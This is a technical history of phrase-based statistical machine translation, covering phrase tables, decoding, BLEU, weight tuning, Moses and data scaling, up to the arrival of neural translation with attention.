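# Phrase-based statistical machine translation and its replacement by neural networks, 2003–2016

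## How a phrase-based system translates a sentence

Phrase-based statistical machine translation relies on counts of word sequences in existing translations. A program builds a phrase table from a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. The table lists short word sequences in one language beside their likely counterparts in the other, each with a probability. A "phrase" is any contiguous run of words, whether or not it forms a grammatical unit. To translate a new sentence, a second program, the decoder, divides it into phrases from the table and searches for the best way to translate and join them. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) gave the method its standard form. The free Moses toolkit spread its use from 2007, and Google Translate used the method until 2016, when neural networks replaced it.

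### The noisy channel and the IBM models

The statistical approach is older than its phrase-based form. At IBM, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, took the view that any English sentence is a possible translation of any French one, with some probability, usually tiny. Translating a French sentence f then means finding the English sentence e for which p(e|f) is highest. By Bayes' theorem p(e|f) equals p(f|e)·p(e)/p(f), and since p(f) is the same for every candidate e, the search can ignore it:

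$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_e \; p(f \mid e)\, p(e)$$

Engineers call this the noisy channel, after the problem of recovering a message garbled by a bad line. The factor p(f|e) is the translation model, and p(e) is the language model, which gives the probability of a string of English words regardless of the French.

*The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) defended translating French into English with a model of how English turns into French. The paper's translation models were crude and assigned most of their probability to strings that are not proper French. This does little harm when the French sentence is given, because the system never has to translate the improper strings. An equally crude direct model of p(e|f) would scatter probability over broken English, which is the output. When the translation model and language model are separate,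 the translation model only has to favour English strings with the right words in roughly the right places, and the language model favours those that form a sentence.

Since f does not occur in p(e), the language model can also be trained on English text that has no translation, which is far more plentiful than translated text. In the 1990 pilot system, the language model was trained on 570,000 English sentences and the translation model on 117,000 sentence pairs. The usual language model is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the n−1 words before it; a trigram model uses the previous two. To show how well a trigram model captures word order, Brown and colleagues scrambled 38 English sentences of ten words or fewer and used the model to choose the most probable arrangement of each. It restored 24 of them exactly and 8 more with the meaning intact.

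The IBM group modelled p(f|e) word by word. One set of probabilities covers how many French words each English word produces (its fertility), a second covers which words they are, and a third covers where they go in the sentence. Parallel corpora do not come with a word alignment, a record of which word goes with which, so the group inferred alignments by an iterative method called expectation maximisation. It starts by assuming that every French word is equally likely as a translation of every English word. It then calculates how probable each alignment is, counts word pairs in proportion, uses the counts to set new probabilities, and repeats. *Red* may co-occur with *porte* in one sentence about a red door, but it co-occurs with *rouge* in many, so the count for *porte* shrinks over the rounds. The resulting probabilities can reflect peculiarities of the corpus. The 1990 system, trained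 on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, gave *bravo* a probability of 0.992 as a translation of *hear*, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where their French-speaking colleagues shout "Bravo!".

In all five models of the 1993 paper, each French word may connect to at most one English word. *To* and *go* cannot jointly produce *aller*, so *go* has to produce it alone while *to* produces nothing. Brown and colleagues knew this was wrong, but they avoided multi-word units because their vocabulary of 42,005 English words allows more than 1.7 billion two-word sequences. They suggested using finished word alignments to find the sequences worth keeping, which is very nearly what phrase-based systems later did.

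### Building the phrase table

Construction starts with GIZA++, a free program that implements the IBM models and so shares their restriction that each word in one language can link to only one word in the other. The remedy is to run it twice, once in each direction. *MOSES Statistical Machine Translation System User Manual and Code Guide* (Koehn, 2022) gives the example of the Spanish sentence "Maria no daba una bofetada a la bruja verde" and its translation "Mary did not slap the green witch". If each Spanish word can link to only one English word, *daba*, *una* and *bofetada* can all link to *slap*, but *no* cannot link to both *did* and *not*. In the other direction, *did* and *not* can both link to *no*, but *slap* can link to only one of *daba*, *una* and *bofetada*.

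The two alignments are then merged. Their intersection contains only the links in both, which are few but reliable. Their union contains the links in either, so it is more complete but has more errors. The usual procedure starts with the intersection and adds links from the union, provided that each new link connects at least one previously unlinked word. It repeatedly adds links next to existing ones until no more qualify, then considers isolated links. Variants differ in whether diagonal neighbours count and how strict the last step is.

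The system extracts phrase pairs from the reconciled alignment. The words in a legal pair link only to each other. Take "gestern las ich das Buch" and "yesterday I read the book", with each German word linked to its obvious English partner. German puts the verb *las* before its subject *ich*. The span *las ich* links to *read* and *I*, which are adjacent in English and link to no other German words, so "las ich" / "I read" is legal. The span *gestern las* links to *yesterday* and *read*. The shortest English phrase containing both is "yesterday I read", but *I* links to *ich*, which is outside the German span, so the system extracts no pair for *gestern las*.

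A five-word sentence has 15 contiguous spans, and 12 of them give a legal pair:

| Span length | Legal pairs | Illegal spans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | gestern / yesterday; las / read; ich / I; das / the; Buch / book | none |
| 2 words | las ich / I read; das Buch / the book | gestern las; ich das |
| 3 words | gestern las ich / yesterday I read; las ich das / I read the | ich das Buch |
| 4 words | gestern las ich das / yesterday I read the; las ich das Buch / I read the book | none |
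| 5 words | the whole sentence | none |

Systems limit phrase length to keep the table manageable. With a limit of three words, 9 of the 12 pairs remain. One of them is "las ich das" / "I read the", which is not a phrase in the grammatical sense but still satisfies the rule. A pair can also include words that have no link, inside it or at its edge.

After doing this for every sentence pair in the corpus, the system turns counts into probabilities by relative frequency:

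$$\phi(\bar f \mid \bar e) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(\bar f, \bar e)}{\sum_{\bar f'} \mathrm{count}(\bar f', \bar e)}$$

Here $\bar f$ is a foreign phrase and $\bar e$ an English one. If the corpus yields "I read" 100 times, 40 of them paired with "las ich", then φ(las ich | I read) is 0.4. In his lecture course *Data Intensive Linguistics*, Koehn (2006) lists real phrase table entries for *den Vorschlag*, with probabilities for the opposite direction, from German to English. *The proposal* has 0.6227, *'s proposal* 0.1068, *a proposal* 0.0341 and *the idea* 0.0250. Lower entries include *the motion* and *it*, the latter at 0.0068. Most of these translations are right in some context, but the table doesn't record which.

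### The score

A candidate translation consists of a segmentation of the foreign sentence into I phrases, an English phrase for each, and an order for the English phrases. The model treats all segmentations as equally likely beforehand. With the lexical weight included, Koehn and colleagues score a candidate as

$$p_{LM}(e)\;\omega^{\mathrm{length}(e)} \prod_{i=1}^{I} \phi(\bar f_i \mid \bar e_i)\; d(\mathrm{start}_i - \mathrm{end}_{i-1})\; p_w(\bar f_i \mid \bar e_i, a)^{\lambda}$$

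and the output is the English sentence with the highest score.

The first factor is a trigram language model, and φ comes straight from the phrase table. The term d is the distortion, the price of reordering. English phrases come out from left to right; start_i is the position of the first foreign word behind the i-th English phrase, and end_{i−1} the position of the last foreign word behind the English phrase before it. The 2003 experiments used a trained distribution for d, but a simpler version does the same job and became common:

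$$d = \alpha^{|\mathrm{start}_i - \mathrm{end}_{i-1} - 1|}$$

with α between 0 and 1. If the decoder takes up the foreign sentence exactly where it left off, the exponent is zero and reordering costs nothing. Every word skipped, forwards or backwards, multiplies the score by another α.

Suppose the decoder translates the running example word by word into "yesterday I read the book". After *gestern* it must jump over *las* to reach *ich* (exponent 1), go back for *las* (exponent 2) and jump ahead again to *das* (exponent 1). The product is α⁴, or one sixteenth if α is 0.5. With the phrases "gestern", "las ich" and "das Buch", the decoder makes no jumps. The stored pair for "las ich" already contains the swap of subject and verb, so the swap incurs no penalty. Much of the method's strength comes from storing such reorderings, as well as idioms such as *es gibt* / *there is*, which make no sense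 when translated word for word.

Relative frequencies are untrustworthy for rare phrases. An English phrase that turned up once in the corpus has exactly one German partner, and the formula gives that partner a probability of 1, however bad the alignment was. Hence the lexical weight p_w, which checks how well the single words inside the pair translate each other, given the alignment a between them. For each foreign word it takes the word translation probability w(f|e), averaged over the English words to which it links, and multiplies these averages together:

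$$p_w(\bar f \mid \bar e, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|\{j : (i,j)\in a\}|} \sum_{(i,j)\in a} w(f_i \mid e_j)$$

The lexical weight checks how well the words in a phrase pair translate each other. For "las ich" / "I read", it is w(las|read)·w(ich|I), where w(las|read) is the probability of "las" given "read". For "no" / "did not", where "no" is linked to both English words, it is the average of w(no|did) and w(no|not). A foreign word with no link counts as a translation of a special empty word. The lexical weight is raised to the power λ, which sets how much it matters, and values around 0.25 worked well.

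The last factor, ω, adjusts for length. Each extra English word multiplies the score by another language-model probability below 1, so the score favours short output. To offset this, the system also multiplies the score by ω, a constant usually slightly above 1, for every English word. The IBM group proposed the same fix for the same problem in 1993, but admitted that it was "treatment of the symptom" and that the cure was better modelling. Later systems gave every factor in the score an adjustable exponent and tuned all the exponents together.

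### The search

The score ranks translations, but the system still has to find the best one. Koehn and Hoang (2012), in *Machine Translation with Open Source Software*, show the options that a phrase table offers for "er geht ja nicht nach hause" (roughly, "he isn't going home"). *Nach* alone may be *after*, *to*, *according to* or *in*; *hause* may be *house*, *home*, *chamber* or *at home*; and the phrase *nach hause* has its own entries. Four options for each of six words would give 4,096 combinations, and the six pieces can be arranged in 720 orders. This makes nearly three million candidates for a very short sentence, even without counting longer phrases.

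The decoder builds a translation by expanding partial translations, called hypotheses, starting with an empty one that covers no foreign words. To expand a hypothesis, it picks a run of uncovered foreign words, picks an English phrase for them from the phrase table, adds that phrase to the end of the English so far, marks the foreign words as covered and updates the score. In the running example, *yesterday* covers one German word, *I read* brings the total to three, and *the book* brings it to five, which completes the hypothesis.

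Some hypotheses are interchangeable for the rest of the translation. The decoder can reach "yesterday I read" by joining "gestern" and "las ich", or by taking "gestern las ich" as one stored phrase. Both routes cover the same German words, end in the same two English words (the only context a trigram model uses to score the next word) and stop at the same place in the German, from which the next distortion penalty is measured. Any continuation will therefore change both scores equally, so the decoder can drop the lower-scoring hypothesis without risk of losing the best translation. This step, called recombination, helps but is not enough, because the remaining problem is still NP-complete, as Koehn (2018) points out in *Machine Translation*. In practice, this means that no known method solves it exactly in reasonable time for long sentences.

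To limit the search, the decoder discards unpromising hypotheses, though it may lose the best translation this way. It sorts hypotheses into stacks by the number of foreign words they cover and keeps only the best few in each stack, called the beam. In 2003 a beam of 100 was enough, and larger ones changed only a few translations. With a fixed beam, the work grows with the square of the sentence length. Koehn and colleagues translated 1,755 sentences of 5 to 15 words in about ten minutes on an ordinary computer, or about a third of a second each.

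Comparing hypotheses in a stack by their scores so far would be unfair, though, because one may have translated two easy words and another two hard ones. The decoder therefore includes an estimate for the words still to be translated, called the future cost. For every translation option, it multiplies the phrase probability by a language-model probability for the English phrase alone, using the first word's frequency, a bigram for the second word and trigrams after that. For each span of the foreign sentence, it then records the score of the best single option or of the best split into two smaller spans, whichever is better. A sentence of n words has n(n+1)/2 spans, 15 in the running example, so the system computes the whole table before decoding starts. If a hypothesis has several untranslated gaps, the decoder multiplies their estimates.

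The estimate leaves out distortion, so a hypothesis that has postponed a heavily penalized jump scores better than it should. In *Faster Beam-Search Decoding for Phrasal Statistical Machine Translation*, Moore and Quirk (2007) added the missing reordering penalty to the widely used Pharaoh decoder. This change, together with pruning unpromising phrases earlier, made the decoder much faster without reducing measured translation quality.

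A translation can be wrong because the decoder discarded the highest-scoring candidate, which is a search error, or because the highest-scoring candidate is itself wrong. Brown and colleagues warned in 1990 that fixing a search error may only produce a sentence that is more probable but still incorrect.

### Where it breaks

Long-distance word order is the obvious weak point. German often puts a participle at the end of a clause, as in "Ich habe das Buch gestern gelesen", literally "I have the book yesterday read". To produce "I read the book yesterday", the decoder translates *Ich habe* as *I*, jumps forward three words to *gelesen*, then jumps back four to *das Buch*. With α at 0.5, the language model has to give the right order a probability more than 128 times higher to offset the penalty for these jumps, other things being equal. Each additional word between *habe* and *gelesen* multiplies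 that factor by four. A single stored phrase could cover the whole stretch, but only if the corpus contained that exact stretch, including its noun and adverb.

The simple distortion term also ignores the words involved, so it gives a necessary jump the same penalty as a mistaken one of the same length. Forbidding all reordering made translations worse, as Koehn told his students, but limiting the distance made them better because the model was unreliable on long moves. Later reordering models learned whether each phrase pair tends to keep its order, swap with its neighbour or jump elsewhere. This made the penalty depend on the phrase, though the choice was still local.

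Agreement between distant words fails for a related reason. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", a trigram model scores *are* and *is* using only the two preceding words, *old cabinet*, which make *is* more likely. The phrase table helps only if a single phrase covers everything from *keys* to the verb.

The system also cannot translate words that are missing from its training corpus. It treats each spelling as a separate symbol, with no connection between *eat* and *eaten*. The IBM group found that only 13 of the 39 forms of the French verb *manger* (to eat) occurred in training text of almost 29 million French words. Even *parler* (to speak), a much more common verb, appeared in only 28 of its 39 forms. If *mange* occurs ten thousand times in the training text but *mangeassent* never does, the system has no translation for *mangeassent*. Phrase-based systems in their basic form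 still had this defect.

### Scoring the output with BLEU

Developers who change a system every day cannot wait weeks for human judges. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed an automatic score that compares a machine's output with one or more human reference translations. The score is based on n-gram precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Unmodified precision would give the output "the the the the the the the" seven out of seven on single words against the reference "The cat is on the mat", since every word occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore limits the credit for each n-gram to its highest count in any single reference. This lowers the example's score to two sevenths, because "the" occurs twice in the reference.

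The score combines clipped precisions p₁ to p₄, for sequences of one to four words, in a geometric mean. Precision alone would reward very short output, so BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty BP, which depends on the output length c and the reference length r:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

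If the reference translation is "yesterday I read the book" and the system outputs "yesterday I read the novel", four of the output's five words match, as do three of its four bigrams, two of its three trigrams and one of its two four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.2, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 0.67, with no brevity penalty because the lengths are equal. The shorter output "yesterday I read the" has perfect precision at every sequence length, so its score is just the brevity penalty, e^(−0.25), or 0.78. The correct translation "I read the book yesterday" scores 0.71, less than the fragment, because its word order differs from the reference's.

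Because of results like these, BLEU is meant for whole test sets. It pools the n-gram counts and lengths of all sentences before computing a score, which is meant to even out such accidents. Papineni and colleagues tested it on translations of Chinese news by three commercial systems and two human translators, and its scores correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of judges who read only the English. A high correlation is fairly easy to get with five data points and a wide gap between the machines and the people, although BLEU also put the two closest systems in the right order.

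Scores range from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. Even human translators cannot expect to score 1, because two good translators rarely choose the same words. On about 500 sentences, a human translator scored 0.3468 against four reference translations, and the same translation scored 0.2571 against two.

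## What raised the scores: simple phrases, tuning and more data

### The 2003 experiments

By 2003 several groups were translating with phrases, but they collected them in different ways and used different decoders, so their scores did not show which way of collecting phrases was best. Koehn and colleagues tested three kinds of phrase table with the same decoder and trigram language model. They trained on Europarl, a free parallel corpus of European Parliament proceedings with over 20 million words in each of eleven languages. Most tests were from German to English and used 10,000 to 320,000 sentence pairs for training.

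One table held every phrase pair consistent with the word alignment. Another kept only the pairs in which both sides are grammatical units. A third came from a more principled model by Marcu and Wong, which learns links between phrases directly instead of building them up from links between words. The first and crudest table did best, though its lead over Marcu and Wong's was small. It also beat IBM Model 4, a word-by-word model, in every language pair they tried:

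| Language pair | IBM Model 4 | Phrases | Phrases with lexical weight | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.2555 | 0.3145 | 0.3247 | +0.0692 |
| Finnish–English | 0.2178 | 0.2742 | 0.2806 | +0.0628 |
| French–English | 0.2787 | 0.3294 | 0.3389 | +0.0602 |
| Swedish–English | 0.3137 | 0.3459 | 0.3554 | +0.0417 |
| English–German | 0.2040 | 0.2361 | 0.2449 | +0.0409 |
| Chinese–English | 0.1190 | 0.1395 | 0.1418 | +0.0228 |

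Some of the gap may come from the search, because the Model 4 system used its own decoder. The German–English test sentences were also at most 15 words long, which left little room for the long-distance reordering that phrase-based systems handle badly.

Restricting phrases to grammatical units lowered translation scores substantially. It removed over 80% of the phrase pairs, leaving 373,000 out of 3.15 million at the largest corpus size. Koehn and colleagues then kept all the pairs and gave the grammatical ones extra weight, but this brought no significant improvement. Even penalising the grammatical pairs did little harm. The restriction excludes useful pairs such as "es gibt" / "there is", in which neither side is a complete grammatical unit.

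Limiting phrases to three words worked about as well as any higher limit, while a limit of two was clearly worse. Raising the limit from three to seven nearly tripled the phrase table, from 2.0 to 5.7 million pairs. The method of merging the two word alignments mattered more than allowing longer phrases, and its best and worst variants differed by about 0.02 BLEU. It also mattered more than the choice of IBM model used to produce the alignments, since the simple Model 2 worked almost as well as Model 4.

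### Tuning for BLEU itself

The noisy channel multiplies the translation model by the language model and gives them equal say. That is correct if both probabilities are correct, but both were rough estimates, and one might deserve more trust than the other. Researchers therefore took the logarithm of the score, which turns the product into a sum, and gave each term an adjustable weight:

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_e \sum_i \lambda_i\, h_i(e,f)$$

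Each h_i is a feature, a number the system computes from the foreign sentence f and a candidate translation e, and λ_i is its weight. If the only features are log p(f|e) and log p(e), and both weights are 1, the formula reduces to the noisy-channel model.

Bertoldi, Haddow and Fouet (2009) point out in *Improved Minimum Error Rate Training in Moses* that features need not be probabilities. A count of the output words can replace the length factor ω, and the sign of its weight determines whether the system favors long or short output. A typical system had features for phrase probabilities and lexical weights in both directions, the language model, distortion, and the number of words and phrases. Using p(e|f) and p(f|e) together worked, although Bayes' theorem does not justify it.

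Researchers had previously chosen the weights that made good reference translations as probable as possible. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) instead chose the weights that gave the system's output the best score on a separate tuning set, often one or two thousand sentences. He could therefore tune the system directly for the metric used to judge it, such as BLEU.

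Tuning the weights is difficult because BLEU does not change smoothly with them. A small change in the weights usually leaves every output sentence, and therefore the score, the same. At some point one sentence switches to a different candidate and the score jumps. Methods that follow the slope to better weights are useless because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps.

Och's solution was to vary one weight at a time and calculate where all the jumps are. The decoder first lists its best candidates for each sentence, perhaps a hundred of them. With the other weights fixed, a candidate's score is a + wh, where w is the weight that varies, h is the candidate's value for that feature, and a is the total from the other features. As a function of w, this is a straight line. Here are three candidates for "er geht ja nicht nach hause", with invented numbers and with w as the weight of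 the language model:

| Candidate | Score | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| he goes yes not home | −2 − 6w | w is below 0.5 |
| he does not go home | −3 − 4w | w is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| he is at home | −6 − 2w | w is above 1.5 |

If the language model has too little weight, the system chooses the literal translation, and if it has too much, the system chooses a fluent sentence that means something else. Each candidate's score is a straight line when plotted against the weight w, so the output changes only where the top line crosses another. Setting the two scores equal, −2 − 6w = −3 − 4w, gives the exact crossing point, w = 0.5.

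The program collects the crossing points from all the sentences in the tuning set and sorts them. Between two neighbouring points, no sentence's chosen translation changes, so BLEU is constant and one calculation per interval covers every possible value of w. At each crossing point, the program only has to update the n-gram counts of the sentence whose translation has changed. It then sets w to a value inside the best interval. This search finds even narrow intervals that a search trying w at regular steps could miss.

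The search is exact only for one weight at a time and only for the listed candidates. Adjusting the weights in turn can end at a setting that no change to a single weight improves, even though a better setting exists, so programs usually start several times from random settings. New weights can also give the top score to translations that were not on the list. The decoder therefore translates the tuning set again, adds any new candidates, and repeats the process until none appear. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) extended the method from lists to lattices, graphs that store far more candidates in compact form.

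Two tuning runs of the same system could still end with different weights and scores, which made small improvements hard to trust. A survey by Neubig and Watanabe covers half a dozen families of alternatives to Och's method, several of which can handle many more features. Och's method nevertheless remained the standard for over a decade.

### Moses

To test a better reordering model, a research group needed a complete translation system. GIZA++ was free, but the Pharaoh decoder came without source code, and most groups had to write many of the other parts themselves. Koehn, Hoang and colleagues (2007) released Moses, a complete system with its source code.

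Moses contained a decoder and the programs to prepare text, run GIZA++, merge the alignments, build and score the phrase table, train a reordering model and tune the weights. It relied on outside tools such as SRILM for the language model. Features that were new at the time let users attach grammatical information, such as a dictionary form, to each word, and let the decoder take uncertain input from a speech recogniser. New compact file formats also let it use phrase tables too large for a computer's memory.

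With Moses, a student could build a respectable system from a downloaded corpus. More importantly for research, two groups could start from the same baseline and change one component each, which made differences in score much easier to interpret. The free system was also a good one. Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini (2012), in *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data*, used it alongside Portage, which the National Research Council Canada shared only with partners. Earlier tests had shown that the two systems improved with more data in nearly the same way.

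### More text

Och had meanwhile joined Google, which had far more text and computers than any university. In a 2005 talk he showed that BLEU for Arabic–English kept rising as his team doubled the language model's training text, well into the billions of words. That year Google's system ranked first for both Arabic and Chinese in the evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. In April 2006 Google launched a statistical version of Google Translate, beginning with Arabic and English. It kept using Systran's rule-based software for other languages until 2007.

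*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described how Google trained language models on up to 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), which gave about 300 billion distinct n-grams. Most possible five-word sequences still never occur in such a corpus, and giving one a probability of zero would rule out any sentence containing it. The usual remedy, Kneser–Ney smoothing, takes a little probability from the n-grams in the corpus and spreads it over the rest so that the total stays at 1. This requires several passes over the data, and took 400 of Google's machines two days on 31 billion words.

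For the largest corpora, Brants and colleagues used a much cruder rule, which they named Stupid Backoff:

$$S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1}^{i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\mathrm{count}(w_{i-n+1}^{i})}{\mathrm{count}(w_{i-n+1}^{i-1})} & \text{if } \mathrm{count}(w_{i-n+1}^{i}) > 0 \\[2ex] \alpha\, S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+2}^{i-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_{i-n+1}^{i}$ is the n-gram that ends in the word $w_i$. If the n-gram is in the corpus, its score is its relative frequency. If not, the system drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter n-gram and multiplies the result by α, usually 0.4. If *read the novel* never occurs, but *novel* follows *the* in 3 cases out of 1,000, the score of *novel* after *read the* is 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012. If the shorter n-gram is missing too, the system repeats this step, down to the frequency of the single word.

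Stupid Backoff's scores for all possible next words don't add up to 1, so they are not probabilities, but the decoder doesn't need probabilities because it only compares candidates. Kneser–Ney gave better translations with small corpora, but the difference shrank as the corpus grew. Stupid Backoff also needed so little computation that it could be used on corpora too large for Kneser–Ney.

Each doubling of news text for the language model added about 0.5 BLEU points (on a scale of 0 to 100) in these experiments, and each doubling of general web text added about 0.15. Turchi and colleagues measured the effect of parallel data, using up to 18.3 million French–English and 5 million Chinese–English sentence pairs. They trained both the translation model and the language model on each sample, so their figures combine the two effects. The last column below is calculated from the gain per doubling.

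| Data that doubles | Test text | BLEU points per doubling | Growth in data for one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English sentence pairs | same source (United Nations) | 2.1 | 1.4 times |
| Chinese–English sentence pairs | other sources | 0.6 | 3.2 times |
| French–English sentence pairs | same sources | 1.5 | 1.6 times |
| French–English sentence pairs | medicines agency documents | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
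| French–English sentence pairs | news | 0.6 | 3.2 times |
| English news, language model only | news | about 0.5 | 4 times |
| English web text, language model only | news | about 0.15 | about 100 times |

Text that resembles the test set is worth several times as much as text that does not. Turchi and colleagues varied the data for the translation model and the language model separately, and found that the translation model's data contributed about 30% more. They also concluded that a moderate increase in data could easily outweigh the small gains researchers were getting from adjusting the model.

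When each doubling of the data adds the same number of points, each further point takes much more data than the last. At 0.6 points per doubling, a system with 18 million sentence pairs needs about 58 million to gain one point on news and about 180 million to gain a second. These pairs had to come from text that translators had already produced for other purposes, and most language pairs did not have that much.

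The gain from each doubling of the training data could shrink as the data grew. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) gives scores for a phrase-based system over ten doublings of its parallel corpus, up to several hundred million words. The score rose from 16.4 to 28.6, with 1.7 points from the first doubling and 0.8 from the last. With a large additional language model, it rose from 21.8 to 30.4, and the last doubling added only 0.3. The benefit of the large language model fell from 5.4 points to 1.8 as the parallel corpus grew, so the two kinds of data were partly substitutes for each other.

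### How universities caught up

Universities could download the same web pages as Google, but they had difficulty making use of them. Miles Osborne of the University of Edinburgh had built a language model from 144 billion tokens of web text, after removing duplicates and spam. In a mailing-list message titled *Deviations in language models on the web*, Osborne (2010) called it "next-to-impossible" to get anything from such data that improved translation. He suspected that word frequencies on the web differed too much from those in edited text.

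Three years later a group that included Edinburgh researchers did get an improvement from the same web collection. In *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation*, Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues added a training program to KenLM, Kenneth Heafield's free language-model toolkit. Earlier tools such as SRILM held all the n-grams in memory. The new program keeps them on disk, sorts them so that those it needs together are adjacent, and reads them in order. It trained a full Kneser–Ney model on 126 billion tokens in 2.8 days, using one machine with 140 gigabytes of memory.

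They added this model to Edinburgh's Moses system for the 2013 round of WMT, a yearly public competition in machine translation. Among entries restricted to the official training data, that system had the highest BLEU score in all three language pairs they tested. The extra model raised the score by 0.8 points in each pair, from 27.4 to 28.2 for Czech–English, 32.6 to 33.4 for French–English and 31.8 to 32.6 for Spanish–English. The original system had used 7 billion tokens of English, so the gain was roughly 0.2 points per doubling, close to Google's figure for web text. The web model was a separate feature with its own weight, used alongside a language model trained on cleaner text, which may partly explain why it succeeded where Osborne's had failed.

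In *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) trained an English model on 975 billion tokens, about half as many as Google had used seven years before, and released it publicly. Adding their models to strong systems raised scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, depending on the language pair. For English–Spanish on the 2013 test set, the first 50 million lines of web text added 0.6 points, and the next 1.25 billion lines added only another 0.5. These gains may be too high, since Buck and colleagues could not rule out that some test sentences were on the web pages used for training.

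### Doubts about BLEU

Researchers used BLEU both to tune their systems and to measure the results, so any fault in the score affected the systems too. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

Part of their argument is that BLEU gives credit for short sequences that match a reference but does not check how those sequences fit together. If 7 of the 11 neighbouring word pairs in a 12-word output match the reference, cutting the output at the other 4 pairs leaves 5 pieces. These can be arranged in any of 120 orders, most of them nonsense, without lowering the score. BLEU also treats all words alike, so leaving out *not* lowers the score no more than leaving out *the*.

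Human judges also disagreed with BLEU. In NIST's 2005 Arabic–English evaluation, the entry they ranked first came only sixth by BLEU. That entry was unusual because English speakers who knew no Arabic had edited the machine's output. In a French–English comparison closer to everyday research, judges preferred Systran's rule-based translations to those of a phrase-based system with a clearly higher BLEU score. A phrase-based system copies its word sequences from human translations, often from the same kind of text as the test set, and is tuned to match them. BLEU gives a rule-based system no credit for correct wording that differs from the human translations. This bias makes BLEU a poor guide to whether phrase-based systems had overtaken rule-based ones, or by how much.

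Callison-Burch and his co-authors still thought BLEU suitable for tracking changes to a single system, comparing similarly designed systems and setting feature weights, which covers most of what researchers did with it every day. Because BLEU costs almost nothing and needs no human judges, it also makes it possible to test many small changes. This point still appeared in Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Speech and Language Processing Lecture 13* (2014).

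Chance differences were easier to deal with. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, proposed drawing many new test sets at random from the sentences of the original one, allowing repeats, and counting how often one system beats the other. If it wins in at least 95% of the draws, the difference is probably not due to which sentences were in the test. He found that even 300 sentences could be enough. The test doesn't show whether the system with the higher BLEU score translates better, so WMT continued to use human rankings as the official result and published BLEU alongside them.

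## How neural translation overtook it, 2013–2016

### Neural networks as parts of a statistical system

Neural networks entered machine translation as extra features in the weighted score. In 2006 Holger Schwenk and colleagues used a neural language model to rescore the candidates of a phrase-based system. An n-gram model treats *proposal* and *suggestion* as unrelated symbols, but a neural language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. What it learns about one word therefore carries over to similar words. In 2014 Jacob Devlin and colleagues gave such a model 11 words of the foreign sentence as well as the three previous words of the translation. Adding this model to a strong Arabic–English statistical system raised its score by 3 BLEU points.

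Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, used a neural network in a Moses system to score how well the two sides of a phrase pair match. The network's vocabulary was limited to the 15,000 most frequent words of each language. Systems of this kind still divided the sentence into stored phrases and reordered them. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) point out in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that these systems inherited the shortcomings of the phrase-based method.

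### One network for the whole sentence

The alternative was to have one network do the whole job. In his slides *Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich (2018) traces the idea to a 1987 network with a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words, and dates the first modern system to 2013. The version that caught on came from Google a year later, in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014). One part, the encoder, reads the foreign sentence word by word and condenses it into a single vector of fixed length. The other part, the decoder, starts from that vector and writes the translation one word at a time. The probability of a translation Y of the sentence X is the product of the probabilities of its words:

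$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1};\, X)$$

Here y₀ is a start marker. Each factor depends on the entire foreign sentence and on every word written so far, whereas a trigram model uses only the previous two. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the network can still use *keys* when it chooses between *is* and *are*. It has no phrase table, so an exact string does not need to have appeared in its training data. It also has no separate alignment, reordering and language models to build and weight against each other, because training adjusts all its numbers together to make the human translations in the parallel corpus more probable.

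On the English–French test set of WMT 2014, Sutskever and colleagues' network scored 34.8 and a phrase-based system scored 33.3, the same as Cho and colleagues' Moses system with default settings. The best phrase-based system scored 37.0. Sutskever and colleagues reached 36.5 by using their network to choose among the lower-scoring phrase-based system's 1,000 best candidates.

One weakness was that a vector of fixed length has to hold a sentence of any length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck and removed it with a method now called attention. The encoder keeps one vector x_t for each of the M foreign words. Before writing each word, the decoder gives every foreign word a relevance score s_t, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors:

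$$p_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(s_k)}, \qquad a = \sum_{t=1}^{M} p_t\, x_t$$

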